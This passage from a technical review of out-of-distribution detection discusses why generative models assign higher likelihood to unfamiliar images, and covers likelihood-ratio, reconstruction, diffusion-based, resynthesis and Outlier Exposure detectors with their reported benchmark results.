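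The volume term in Glow's log-likelihood at first seemed to explain why house numbers scored higher than CIFAR-10 images. House numbers scored slightly lower on the Gaussian term, as they should, but much higher on the volume term. Nalisnick and colleagues then trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and it still assigned house numbers the higher likelihood.

For this constant-volume version they could derive an approximate prediction. They expanded log p(x) around the average image and assumed that both data sets have the same average, which is roughly true. The difference in expected log-likelihood is then

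E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR[log p(x)] ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian and the α's depend on the network's weights. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels. Squares can't be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN almost regardless of the weights. House numbers have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around it. In line with this, fading images towards grey raised their likelihood. The derivation is only accurate near the average image and doesn't cover ordinary Glow, but the same ordering of variances also matched the results for a model trained on ImageNet.

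### Typicality

Nothing guarantees that the most probable-looking images are ones the model would ever produce. A standard Gaussian with d = 3,072 dimensions shows why. Its log density at a point z is

log p(z) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖z‖²/2

which is highest at the origin. For a random sample, ‖z‖² is the sum of 3,072 squared numbers that average 1 each, so it is close to 3,072. The sample therefore lies about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 units from the origin, give or take a unit or two, and its log density is about 1,536 nats below the peak. Samples don't land near the peak because there is so little room there. A ball of half the radius has 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the volume, and a density up to e¹⁵³⁶ (about 2²²¹⁶) times higher can't make up for that.

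The region where samples do fall is called the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that house numbers have a high density under the CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set. The model never generated anything like a house number, which fits. They proposed to flag inputs whose likelihood is abnormal in either direction. For a batch of M images, the score is

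T = | (1/M) Σ_m −log p(x_m) − H |

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training images. A high score means "unfamiliar", and the threshold comes from repeated samples of held-out familiar images.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image ones, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gave CIFAR images almost the same distribution of likelihoods as faces, so no threshold on T could separate them. Averaging over a batch makes a small shift in likelihood visible, but it requires many images from the same unfamiliar source, which is a serious limitation for a detector that has to judge one image at a time.

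Glow's behavior also doesn't fully match the Gaussian example. Choi and colleagues measured how far Glow places images from the origin of its Gaussian space. CIFAR-10 images should have been about 55.4 units away, but the average distances for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA ranged from 42 to 54. Scoring images by their distance from the sphere of radius 55.4 gave an AUROC of 0.744 on SVHN and 0.229 on CelebA.

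### An ensemble score that others could not reproduce

Choi and colleagues got much better results by penalising disagreement among five independently trained models, with a score named after the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion:

WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)]

The mean and variance are taken over the models θ, and a low WAIC marks an input as unfamiliar. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC raised the AUROC to 1.00 on SVHN and 0.997 on CelebA. This puzzled Choi and colleagues, because in a simple Gaussian example WAIC, like likelihood, is highest at the origin and so can't identify the typical set. They concluded that typicality could not be the only reason for the reversal.

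That conclusion rests on a WAIC result that did not replicate. Nalisnick and colleagues trained their own five Glow models in 2019 and found that SVHN's WAIC scores overlapped with CIFAR-10's or exceeded them. Removing two differences between their training procedure and the original did not change this. Even in the original experiments, WAIC detected upside-down CIFAR-10 images at about chance level, with an AUROC of 0.504, compared with 0.842 for ODIN. An upside-down horse has the same colours and textures as an upright one, so this failure suggests that the density models had learned little beyond colour and texture.

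### Backgrounds, complexity and neighbouring pixels

Several groups traced the reversal to such low-level properties. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) split an image into a background and a part that carries its meaning. In an autoregressive model the log-likelihood is a sum over pixels, so a large, predictable background can dominate it. For a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its share of black pixels was 0.85. MNIST digits have large black backgrounds, so they received high likelihoods.

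Ren and colleagues cancel the background by training another model, p₀, on images in which they have replaced some pixel values at random, typically 10% to 30%. The noise destroys objects more than it destroys background statistics, so both models should give the background about the same likelihood. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

and a low value means "unfamiliar". The table compares its AUROC with those of other detectors in their tests. The last column concerns DNA fragments of 250 letters, with ten known classes of bacteria and 60 classes discovered later.

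| Score | Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | CIFAR-10, SVHN | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.626 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.930 | 0.755 |
| WAIC, 5 models | 0.221 | 0.146 | 0.628 |
| MSP | 0.734 | 0.910 | 0.634 |
| ODIN (adapted for DNA) | 0.752 | 0.938 | 0.697 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.942 | 0.728 | 0.525 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.695 |

The likelihood ratio corrected both reversals, and WAIC again failed. On CIFAR-10, however, the corrected density model only matched the better classifier scores. Those scores have the advantage of class labels, but anyone who already has a classifier gains little from training two more networks. The DNA result is more impressive because the new bacteria are related to the known ones and every other score did worse. In the DNA data, the share of the letters G and C acted as the background.

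The ratio also depends on how much noise is added to the background model's training images. Ren and colleagues chose the amount using a separate unfamiliar data set, notMNIST for the Fashion-MNIST model. Of the nine settings they tried, six had an AUROC below 0.5 on notMNIST, and the best reached 0.798. When they tuned on slightly corrupted clothing images instead, without any unfamiliar images, they still got an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST. Choi, Yoon and colleagues later reported in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) that methods trained on perturbed inputs fail for certain unfamiliar data sets, and proposed a ratio that needs only one model.

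Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blame complexity in general. Simple images are easy to predict, whatever they show, so they get a high likelihood. Serrà and colleagues estimate complexity with an ordinary image compressor. If L(x) is the length of the compressed file in bits and d the number of values, their score is

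S(x) = −(1/d) log₂ p(x) − L(x)/d

and a high value means "unfamiliar". The score compares how many bits the density model needs with how many a general-purpose compressor needs. Suppose the compressor needed 6 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 4 for a house number. With Glow's averages from above, the scores would be 3.46 − 6 = −2.54 and 2.39 − 4 = −1.61, so the house number would correctly look less familiar. Serrà and colleagues report results comparable to or better than existing detectors over a wide range of data sets.

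Complexity correction is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor gives shorter codes to images that are more probable under its implicit model, so the negative code length, −L(x), acts as the log-likelihood of a background model that needs no training. This method doesn't require choosing a noise level, but it still requires choosing a compressor.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn local pixel correlations and transformations that work for almost any image. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) explains this through the coupling layers, which hide part of the image and predict it from the rest. They can usually predict it well from neighbouring pixels without any knowledge of what the picture shows, so they also do well on a house number. When Kirichenko and colleagues changed the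 coupling layers to push the flow towards the meaning of the images, detection improved. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the supposed cause and the effect changed. They also found that properties that help a flow generate sharp images can make it worse at detection.

These accounts fit together because low variance, large plain backgrounds and small compressed files are all features of images whose pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours. The coupling-layer explanation applies only to flows, but PixelCNN also predicts pixels from nearby ones.

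### Would a perfect density model work?

Researchers disagreed about whether better models would solve the problem. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute the failures to errors in the estimated density, which would make typicality unnecessary. If the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images never produces house numbers, it assigns them zero density, and a perfect model would reject all of them.

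A very small error can make a density model assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution ones. Suppose a model scores 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and gives house numbers zero probability. Mixing in a model of house numbers with a weight of 0.1% lowers the log-likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.001 nats, too little to notice in training. Glow scores 2.057 bits per dimension on house numbers when trained on them, and the small weight adds only about 10 bits per image. The mixture would therefore score about 2.06 bits per dimension on house numbers, far lower than on CIFAR-10, even though only one in a thousand of its samples would come from the house-number model. Training for average likelihood does almost nothing to prevent this kind of error.

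Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the true density can't settle which inputs are unfamiliar, because its values depend on how the data are written down. If an invertible function g re-encodes every input as y = g(x), the change-of-variables formula gives

p_y(y) = p_x(x) / |det ∂g/∂x|

The determinant can differ from one input to another, so re-encoding can reverse their order.

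Suppose a file format stores the square root of each brightness value between 0 and 1. The pictures stay the same, but their densities change. The slope of the square root is 5 at a brightness of 0.01 and about 0.56 at 0.81, so the density of a dark image drops by a factor of 5 for every value, while that of a bright image rises by a factor of 1.8. Over 3,072 values, a uniformly dark image loses about 6,750 nats of log-density relative to a uniformly bright one, almost three times the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

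Some re-encodings even make the density constant. This happens when a single number with a continuous distribution is replaced by the share of the data below it. Neither low density nor the typicality test can then detect out-of-distribution inputs, because every input has the same log density.

Le Lan and Dinh's objection applies only where familiar and unfamiliar inputs both have nonzero true density. If the true density of house numbers is exactly zero, it stays zero under any smooth re-encoding. The objection also doesn't explain the reversal in the PixelCNN of Nalisnick and colleagues, because that model assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and renaming the values doesn't change their probabilities. It does show that a threshold on density needs some justification for the chosen coordinates. A likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because re-encoding divides p(x)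 and p₀(x) by the same factor.

### Likelihood after 2021

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend the likelihood ratio as the principled method and deny that higher likelihoods for out-of-distribution inputs are a paradox. The ratio compares an input's likelihood under the two distributions it might have come from. Methods differ mainly in their second distribution, which might be noisy images or the implicit model of a compressor. Researchers still have to choose this distribution, but doing so makes their assumption about unfamiliar inputs explicit.

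*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that plain likelihood is the optimal score if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly over the space. In pixel space, such inputs are random noise, which Glow's likelihood had already detected perfectly in 2018. Images of house numbers are nothing like uniform noise. Järve and colleagues therefore ask whether working in pixel space causes the problem, and train a density model on the features of an already trained ResNet-18 classifier instead. Blum and colleagues had earlier fitted flows to the features of a segmentation network.

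Newer generative models did not remove the bias towards simple images. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images step by step, and their training gives a lower bound on log p(x) with a contribution from each noise level. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the contributions from low noise levels, where the model restores fine detail. It corrects for complexity with another likelihood ratio and reports results comparable to the best detectors based on generative models. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that the bound from a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly on photographs of textures but did reasonably well on plants and animals. They also found that a density model of features could be a better detector despite a worse fit.

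*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) returns to flows but doesn't use the likelihood. It uses continuous flows, which gradually transform an image into Gaussian noise, and tests whether the resulting numbers look like a Gaussian sample. The method assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images end up in different regions of the noise space. Choi and colleagues had tried a crude version that measured only distance from the sphere. A test of the whole distribution can detect departures from a Gaussian that don't change this distance.

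## Detection by reconstruction, from autoencoders to resynthesised street scenes

Reconstruction methods avoid estimating a density and instead score an image by how badly a network trained on familiar images reproduces it, so a high score means "unfamiliar". The usual network is an autoencoder, which has two parts. An encoder E compresses the image x into a short list of numbers, the code, and a decoder D rebuilds the image from that code. The score is the squared difference over all pixels:

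R(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

The code is normally smaller than the image, because otherwise the network could copy its input. This bottleneck forces the network to use whatever its training images have in common. An autoencoder trained only on images of the digit 2 might use the few numbers in its code for slant, stroke width and the size of the loop, which would leave it no way to represent a 7. Detection relies on the 7 being reconstructed poorly as a result. But training only lowers the error on familiar images and does nothing to raise it on unfamiliar ones.

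### Why autoencoders also rebuild unfamiliar images

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, tested the assumption that autoencoders rebuild unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones. They trained each autoencoder on a single MNIST digit and treated the other nine as unfamiliar. One autoencoder trained on 0s, which compressed each image to 16 numbers, rebuilt some other digits more accurately than about half of the 0s in the test set.

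Their explanation is geometric. Suppose the training data lie on a short stretch of a straight line in a plane, and the code is the position along that line. The decoder then rebuilds every point on the line perfectly, including points a thousand units beyond the training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) describes the worst case, in which an anomaly far from all the training data scores no higher than any training example.

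Denouden and colleagues therefore also measure the Mahalanobis distance from the code to the average training code. They divide this distance and the reconstruction error each by its standard deviation on held-out familiar images, then add the two. The table gives the AUROC for autoencoders trained on the digit 2.

| Numbers in the code | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 798 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
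| Reconstruction error alone | 0.872 | 0.900 | 0.827 | 0.696 | 0.699 | 0.652 |
| Error plus distance | 0.820 | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.787 | 0.599 |

Reconstruction error alone works best with a code of four numbers and gets much worse as the code grows. Adding the distance helps a lot at intermediate sizes but makes detection worse for the smallest and largest codes. Performance also depends on the training digit. Autoencoders trained on 1s reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 from the error alone at every code size, while the best result for 8s was 0.778. A network that has only learned to draw single strokes presumably can't draw anything else, whereas the curves of an 8 also appear in many other digits.

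Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, also blame shared parts, such as edges, along with decoders that are too powerful. Their remedy, MemAE, keeps the decoder from seeing the code z directly. The network learns a memory of N typical codes m_1, …, m_N and replaces z with a mixture of them:

ẑ = Σ_i w_i m_i

The weights w_i come from a softmax over the cosine similarity between z and each stored code. MemAE then sets small weights to zero and rescales the rest, because a mixture of many stored codes could reproduce an anomaly. The reconstruction of an unfamiliar image should therefore look like a familiar image, which makes the reconstruction error large.

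A simpler remedy is to narrow the bottleneck. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) recommends compressing the latent code as much as possible while keeping the network able to reconstruct familiar images.

In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) compared versions of all three remedies. Each column heading in the table of their AUROC values gives the training data, then the unfamiliar images.

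| Detector | Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | CIFAR-10, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.750 | 0.032 | 0.994 |
| Autoencoder with a smaller code | 0.951 | 0.027 | 0.988 |
| Autoencoder with distance added | 0.949 | 0.045 | 0.993 |
| MemAE, recommended memory size | 0.569 | 0.042 | 0.986 |
| MemAE, 2,000 stored codes | 0.884 | 0.268 | 0.952 |

An AUROC of 0.032 means that the autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 almost always rebuilt house numbers better than CIFAR-10 images. This is the same reversal that made likelihood scores fail. Graham and colleagues observe that these methods work when the familiar images have simpler textures than the unfamiliar ones, and fail when the familiar images are more complicated.

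None of the remedies fixed detection in the CIFAR-10 column. Gong and colleagues had described MemAE as insensitive to the number of stored codes, but on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST its AUROC ranged from 0.286 with 50 codes to 0.884 with 2,000. The larger memory also made detection slightly worse in the last column, so a developer would need to know what the unfamiliar images look like to choose a good memory size. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still describes why autoencoders fail, and when they can be relied on, as insufficiently understood.

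### Diffusion models and an adjustable bottleneck

Graham and colleagues replaced the fixed code with noise. In a diffusion model, the noisy version of an image x_0 at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is random Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t goes from 0 to 1,000. With little noise, almost all of the image survives and the model only has to tidy it up. With a lot of noise, almost nothing survives and the model generates a new image of the familiar kind. The amount of noise thus acts as the bottleneck, and one trained model covers every setting.

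The detector works as follows.

1. It adds noise to the image at 100 levels, evenly spaced from slight to total.
2. It removes the noise from each noisy version with the diffusion model, which gives 100 reconstructions.
3. It compares each reconstruction with the original in two ways, by squared pixel error and by LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on the inner features of AlexNet, an image classifier.
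4. It expresses each of the 200 results in standard deviations from the average for held-out familiar images, and averages them. A high score means "unfamiliar".

For a model trained on SVHN, reconstructions of familiar house numbers resembled the originals until about step 500 or 600. Images from other data sets began to change after step 100 and hardly resembled the originals by step 400.

The AUROC rose to 0.979 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The method beat the strongest density-based detector in the comparison on 13 of 15 pairs of data sets. Its AUROC never fell below 0.993 on medical images, where the task was to tell one kind of scan from others, such as a chest X-ray from a head CT. Results were weaker for CIFAR-10 against CelebA faces, at 0.685 compared with 0.753 for the plain autoencoder. The AUROC for upside-down CIFAR-10 images was 0.632.

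Much of the gain on house numbers comes from the measure used to compare each image with its reconstruction. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the diffusion method's AUROC was 0.402 with pixel error alone, worse than guessing, and 0.985 with LPIPS alone. The autoencoder baselines used pixel error, so the jump from 0.032 to 0.979 overstates diffusion's own contribution. Neither measure is reliable alone, since LPIPS dropped to 0.505 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA.

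The method is also slow. Even with a fast sampler, the 100 reconstructions take 5,050 runs of the network per image. Using only 25 reconstructions lowers the AUROC by just 0.006 on average and reduces the number of runs to 1,225. This is still more than the 1,000 runs that the standard procedure needs to generate an image from scratch. Graham and colleagues consider the method suitable for medical imaging, where a warning can take minutes, and less suitable for self-driving cars.

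### Why a perfect denoiser can still fail

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show that pixel error can rank images the wrong way round even if the diffusion model is perfect. The best possible denoiser, judged by squared error, outputs the average of all the familiar images that could have produced the noisy one. At a given noise level, the average error on unfamiliar images minus the average error on familiar ones equals

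(V_OOD − V_ID) + mismatch

V is the uncertainty about the clean image that remains even with a denoiser made for that kind of image. The mismatch is the extra error from using a denoiser made for familiar images on unfamiliar ones, and it can't be negative. But if the unfamiliar images are much easier to denoise, the bracket is negative and can outweigh the mismatch.

Suppose every familiar "image" is a single number, either −1 or +1, and the unfamiliar one is 0. Under heavy noise, −1 and +1 are indistinguishable, so the denoiser outputs roughly their average, 0. The squared error is then close to 1 for the familiar numbers and close to 0 for the unfamiliar one. Under light noise, the denoiser recovers −1 and +1 almost exactly and usually moves the 0 towards one of them, so the unfamiliar number has the larger error, as detection requires.

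Their detector, DUO, adds a measurement that stays informative in this example. A small change to a noisy value shifts the prediction more near 0 than near −1 or +1, because the two explanations are about equally likely there. DUO nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how strongly an inner layer of the denoiser responds, and combines this sensitivity with the reconstruction error. It chooses the layer and the weighting using only familiar images.

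Javid and colleagues report an average AUROC across 12 pairs of small-image data sets of 0.897 for DUO, 0.838 for the best earlier method and 0.817 for the method of Graham and colleagues. DUO took 0.28 seconds per image, and Graham's method took 3.62 seconds. Javid and colleagues list only 350 network runs per image for Graham's method, so they may have tested a cut-down version.

Sensitivity does not solve the near-OOD problem. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar, Graham's method scored 0.462 and DUO 0.657. With CelebA as the unfamiliar data instead, DUO scored only 0.544. These scores are low even though they are the developers' own measurements.

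Other recent detectors skip the reconstruction and examine the path from image to noise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) also describes this trend. One such detector, DiffPath, runs the network ten times per image and averaged 0.784 in the comparison by Javid and colleagues. It scored 0.887 on CIFAR-100 against CelebA but 0.328 on SVHN against CelebA.

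### Redrawing a street from its labels

A street scene needs a score for every pixel, and autoencoders do poorly there. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, found that they tend to produce a slightly worse copy of the photograph, whatever it contains. Lis and colleagues instead used the segmentation network's own output as the bottleneck:

1. The segmentation network assigns a known class to every pixel, which gives a label map.
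2. A generator, trained to turn label maps into street photographs, draws a new image from this map.
3. A discrepancy network receives the photograph, the drawing and the label map, and gives each pixel a score. A high score means "unexpected".

If the segmentation network labels a box on the road as "road", the generator draws empty road in its place. Subtracting the generated image from the photograph would not single out the box, because the label map records that an object is a car but not its colour, so almost everything differs in colour and detail. The discrepancy network therefore has to learn which differences indicate a labelling error.

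Lis and colleagues trained the discrepancy network without any unfamiliar objects. They took correct label maps of Cityscapes scenes, gave some objects a random wrong class, and used the generator to produce images from the altered maps. The network learned to find the altered objects.

They tested the method on Lost and Found, the dataset from which Fishyscapes Lost and Found was drawn, and on 60 photographs from the web with animals, rocks and other objects on or near roads. It beat dropout, ensembles and an autoencoder trained on patches of road. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) reports its AUROC as 0.82 on Lost and Found and 0.83 on the web photographs.

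The method misses objects that resemble a known class. When the segmentation network labelled an animal "person", the generator drew a person, which looked similar enough that the method did not flag the animal. Lis and colleagues point out that the car would still detect that something was there.

False alarms are harder to justify. The generator can only produce a typical fence or sky, so an unusual fence or a dark sky looks like a discrepancy. Errors in the label map cause more false alarms, because the generator turns a patch of jumbled labels into a smear even where the street is ordinary. The discrepancy network was trained on images generated from correct label maps with whole objects swapped, so its training data didn't include such smears.

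### SynBoost

Di Biase and colleagues designed SynBoost to handle messy label maps. They distinguish three errors a segmentation network can make with an unfamiliar object: giving it one wrong class, splitting it into several classes, or merging it with the background. Swapping the labels of whole objects imitates only the first. If the network labels a dog partly as person and partly as vegetation, the generator renders it as a blur, but the network's predictions for such an object are usually uncertain, and SynBoost uses that uncertainty.

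It computes three extra maps, all of which are high where something may be wrong. One is the softmax entropy, defined earlier for ensembles, here applied to a single network. Another is the softmax distance, which compares the two largest class probabilities at a pixel:

D = 1 − p_largest + p_second

Probabilities of 0.94 and 0.05 give a D of 0.11, while 0.50 and 0.40 give 0.90. The remaining map, the perceptual difference, compares the photograph x with the drawing r through the features F⁽ⁱ⁾ of VGG, a classifier trained on ImageNet:

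V(x, r) = Σ_i (1/M_i) · ‖F⁽ⁱ⁾(x) − F⁽ⁱ⁾(r)‖₁

where M_i is the number of elements in layer i. These features respond to content and structure more than to exact colour, so a red car that the generator has redrawn in blue should produce only a small difference.

SynBoost uses the three maps to guide the network that compares photograph and drawing, then averages them with that network's output to get the final score. Di Biase and colleagues also trained the comparison network on the void regions of Cityscapes, labelling these as anomalies and using the segmentation network's predicted label maps for them. They acknowledge that this gives up the advantage of training without unfamiliar objects.

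The table gives results in percent on the hidden test images of Fishyscapes, whose Static and Web sets are street scenes with objects pasted in. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels flagged. "Resynthesis alone" is the method of Lis and colleagues, rebuilt with newer segmentation and generator networks.

| Detector | Lost and Found, AP | Lost and Found, FPR95 | Static, AP | Static, FPR95 | Web, AP | Web, FPR95 |
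|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 2.9 | 44.8 | 15.4 | 39.8 | 16.6 | 39.8 |
| Resynthesis alone | 5.7 | 48.1 | 29.6 | 27.1 | 12.5 | 51.3 |
| SynBoost | 43.2 | 15.8 | 72.6 | 18.8 | 61.3 | 18.9 |

Resynthesis alone did worse than softmax entropy on the Web set. Its AP was 5.7% on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, despite an AUROC of 0.93 on the original Lost and Found data. SynBoost did much better than both detectors and led the Lost and Found ranking until newer detectors overtook it.

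Ablation tests suggest that much of this improvement came from parts of the method other than the redrawing. On the Lost and Found validation images, the comparison network reached an average AP of 15% without void training or uncertainty maps. Void training raised this to 39%, and giving the network the uncertainty maps raised it to 58%. Averaging the maps into the final score then lowered AP slightly, to 55%, but cut FPR95 from 66% to 40%, because the comparison network alone often made wrong predictions with high confidence.

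SynBoost works with an already trained segmentation network and leaves its labels unchanged, but it has to run several more networks on each photograph. On an Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card, segmentation took 1,256 milliseconds, the generator 192, the perceptual difference 13 and the comparison network 53. The last three steps added 258 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3.6 metres. The whole pipeline took 1.5 seconds, during which the car travels 21 metres.

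A version with lighter segmentation and generator networks took 175 milliseconds in total, including 128 for the additions. Its AP on the Lost and Found validation images was 36.0%, compared with 55.1% for the full version, and its segmentation of ordinary Cityscapes scenes was clearly worse. Even the full version missed small objects and objects that blend into the background.

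## Training with examples of the unfamiliar, and guarantees against altered inputs, 2018–2026

Much of SynBoost's accuracy came from training on void regions as examples of anomalies. Hendrycks and colleagues had introduced a similar method for image classifiers, Outlier Exposure, in 2018. It trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images, in the hope that its confidence will also be low on unfamiliar objects that the collection did not contain.

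### Outlier Exposure

For a familiar image x with label y and an outlier x′, the network minimises, on average,

−log p_y(x) + λ · [ −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′) ]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the cross-entropy between uniform probabilities and the network's predicted probabilities for an outlier. It is lowest when the network assigns a probability of 1/K to each of the K classes. With ten classes, uniform predictions give a value of 2.30, while predicting 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others gives 4.15. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.5 for images. The method changes only the training, and the OOD score is still the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

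For classifiers of very small images, the researchers took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. For TinyImageNet and Places365, a set of scene photographs, they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, minus the usual 1,000 classes. In most experiments, they trained the classifier normally, then for ten more passes over the data with outliers added. The table gives averages over several test sets of unfamiliar images. FPR95 is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged.

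| Training data | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, with Outlier Exposure | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |

Outlier Exposure got these results without tuning on the unfamiliar test sets, unlike ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector in their main experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ early on using separate validation outliers and kept it fixed.

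The method also works on density models. Hendrycks and colleagues continued training a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 with a loss that reaches zero only when the outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds the familiar image's by at least one unit per pixel. The AUROC for detecting SVHN house numbers rose from 0.158 to 0.758, so the model no longer usually assigned them a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. But at the threshold that detected 95% of the house numbers, it still flagged 87% of CIFAR-10 images.

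### A class for everything else

Another approach gives outliers their own class, "none of these", instead of teaching the network to be unsure about them. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier tried this with fooling images, but their search kept finding new ones that the extra class missed. Hendrycks and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure improved classifiers with a reject class, but these still detected unfamiliar images less well than ordinary classifiers trained to give outliers uniform probabilities.

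Li and colleagues tested how far such a class generalises. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, and added a third class of outliers made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, since they resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the third class. Li and colleagues conclude that the extra class works only if the training outliers closely resemble those that appear later.

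The difference may arise because a network has to recognise the extra class by some features, and the images in "everything else" have none in common. A network trained to give uniform probabilities for outliers can treat an image as unfamiliar just because the image shows too little evidence of any known class. The network still has to learn from the outliers how little is too little, so the choice of outliers matters for both methods.

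### Which outliers carry over to others

An experiment from before Outlier Exposure shows how much can go wrong. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) used the same loss as above, except for a constant and the name of the weight. They trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, and a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images caught at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

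| Classifier | Training outliers | Unfamiliar test images | Ordinary training | Training with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SVHN | 13.7 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | TinyImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.5 |

Both classifiers learned to reject the kind of outlier they had trained on. This made the CIFAR-10 classifier slightly worse at detecting other unfamiliar photographs. It could reduce its loss by learning what digits look like, which doesn't help it detect an unfamiliar animal or a bedroom. The house-number classifier had trained on varied photographs as outliers, and the other test sets contained similar photographs.

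The diversity of the outlier images matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from CIFAR-100 and varied the number of outlier classes. Average precision was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes added almost nothing. A sample of 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images worked nearly as well as a much larger one. Familiar images with added noise were useless as outliers because the network learned to recognise the noise.

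The outliers used in training don't have to look like the unfamiliar test images. Training with natural photographs helped the house-number classifier reject emojis and letters. However, when Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with natural photographs as outliers, detection improved on most test sets with new classes but not on MNIST digits. The training also made the classifier less accurate on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

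Outlier Exposure is also weak at detecting unfamiliar classes that are close to the known ones. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, replaced 80 Million Tiny Images, which had drawn criticism for its offensive labels, with OpenImages. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, Outlier Exposure then raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.819 to 0.923. Against CIFAR-10, a near-OOD test of the kind ODIN had also failed, the AUROC went from 0.777 to 0.774.

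Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, measured distances between features and attributed most of the method's success on the usual small benchmarks to overlap between the training outliers and the test outliers. This fits the results above and would also explain why the method did much worse in their large-scale tests. For large data sets, they found it hard to collect outliers that reflect everything a classifier might meet. Some later methods try to make the available outliers cover more cases. One that Wang and colleagues describe, DAL, considers all distributions within a certain distance of the training outliers and trains on the worst of them.

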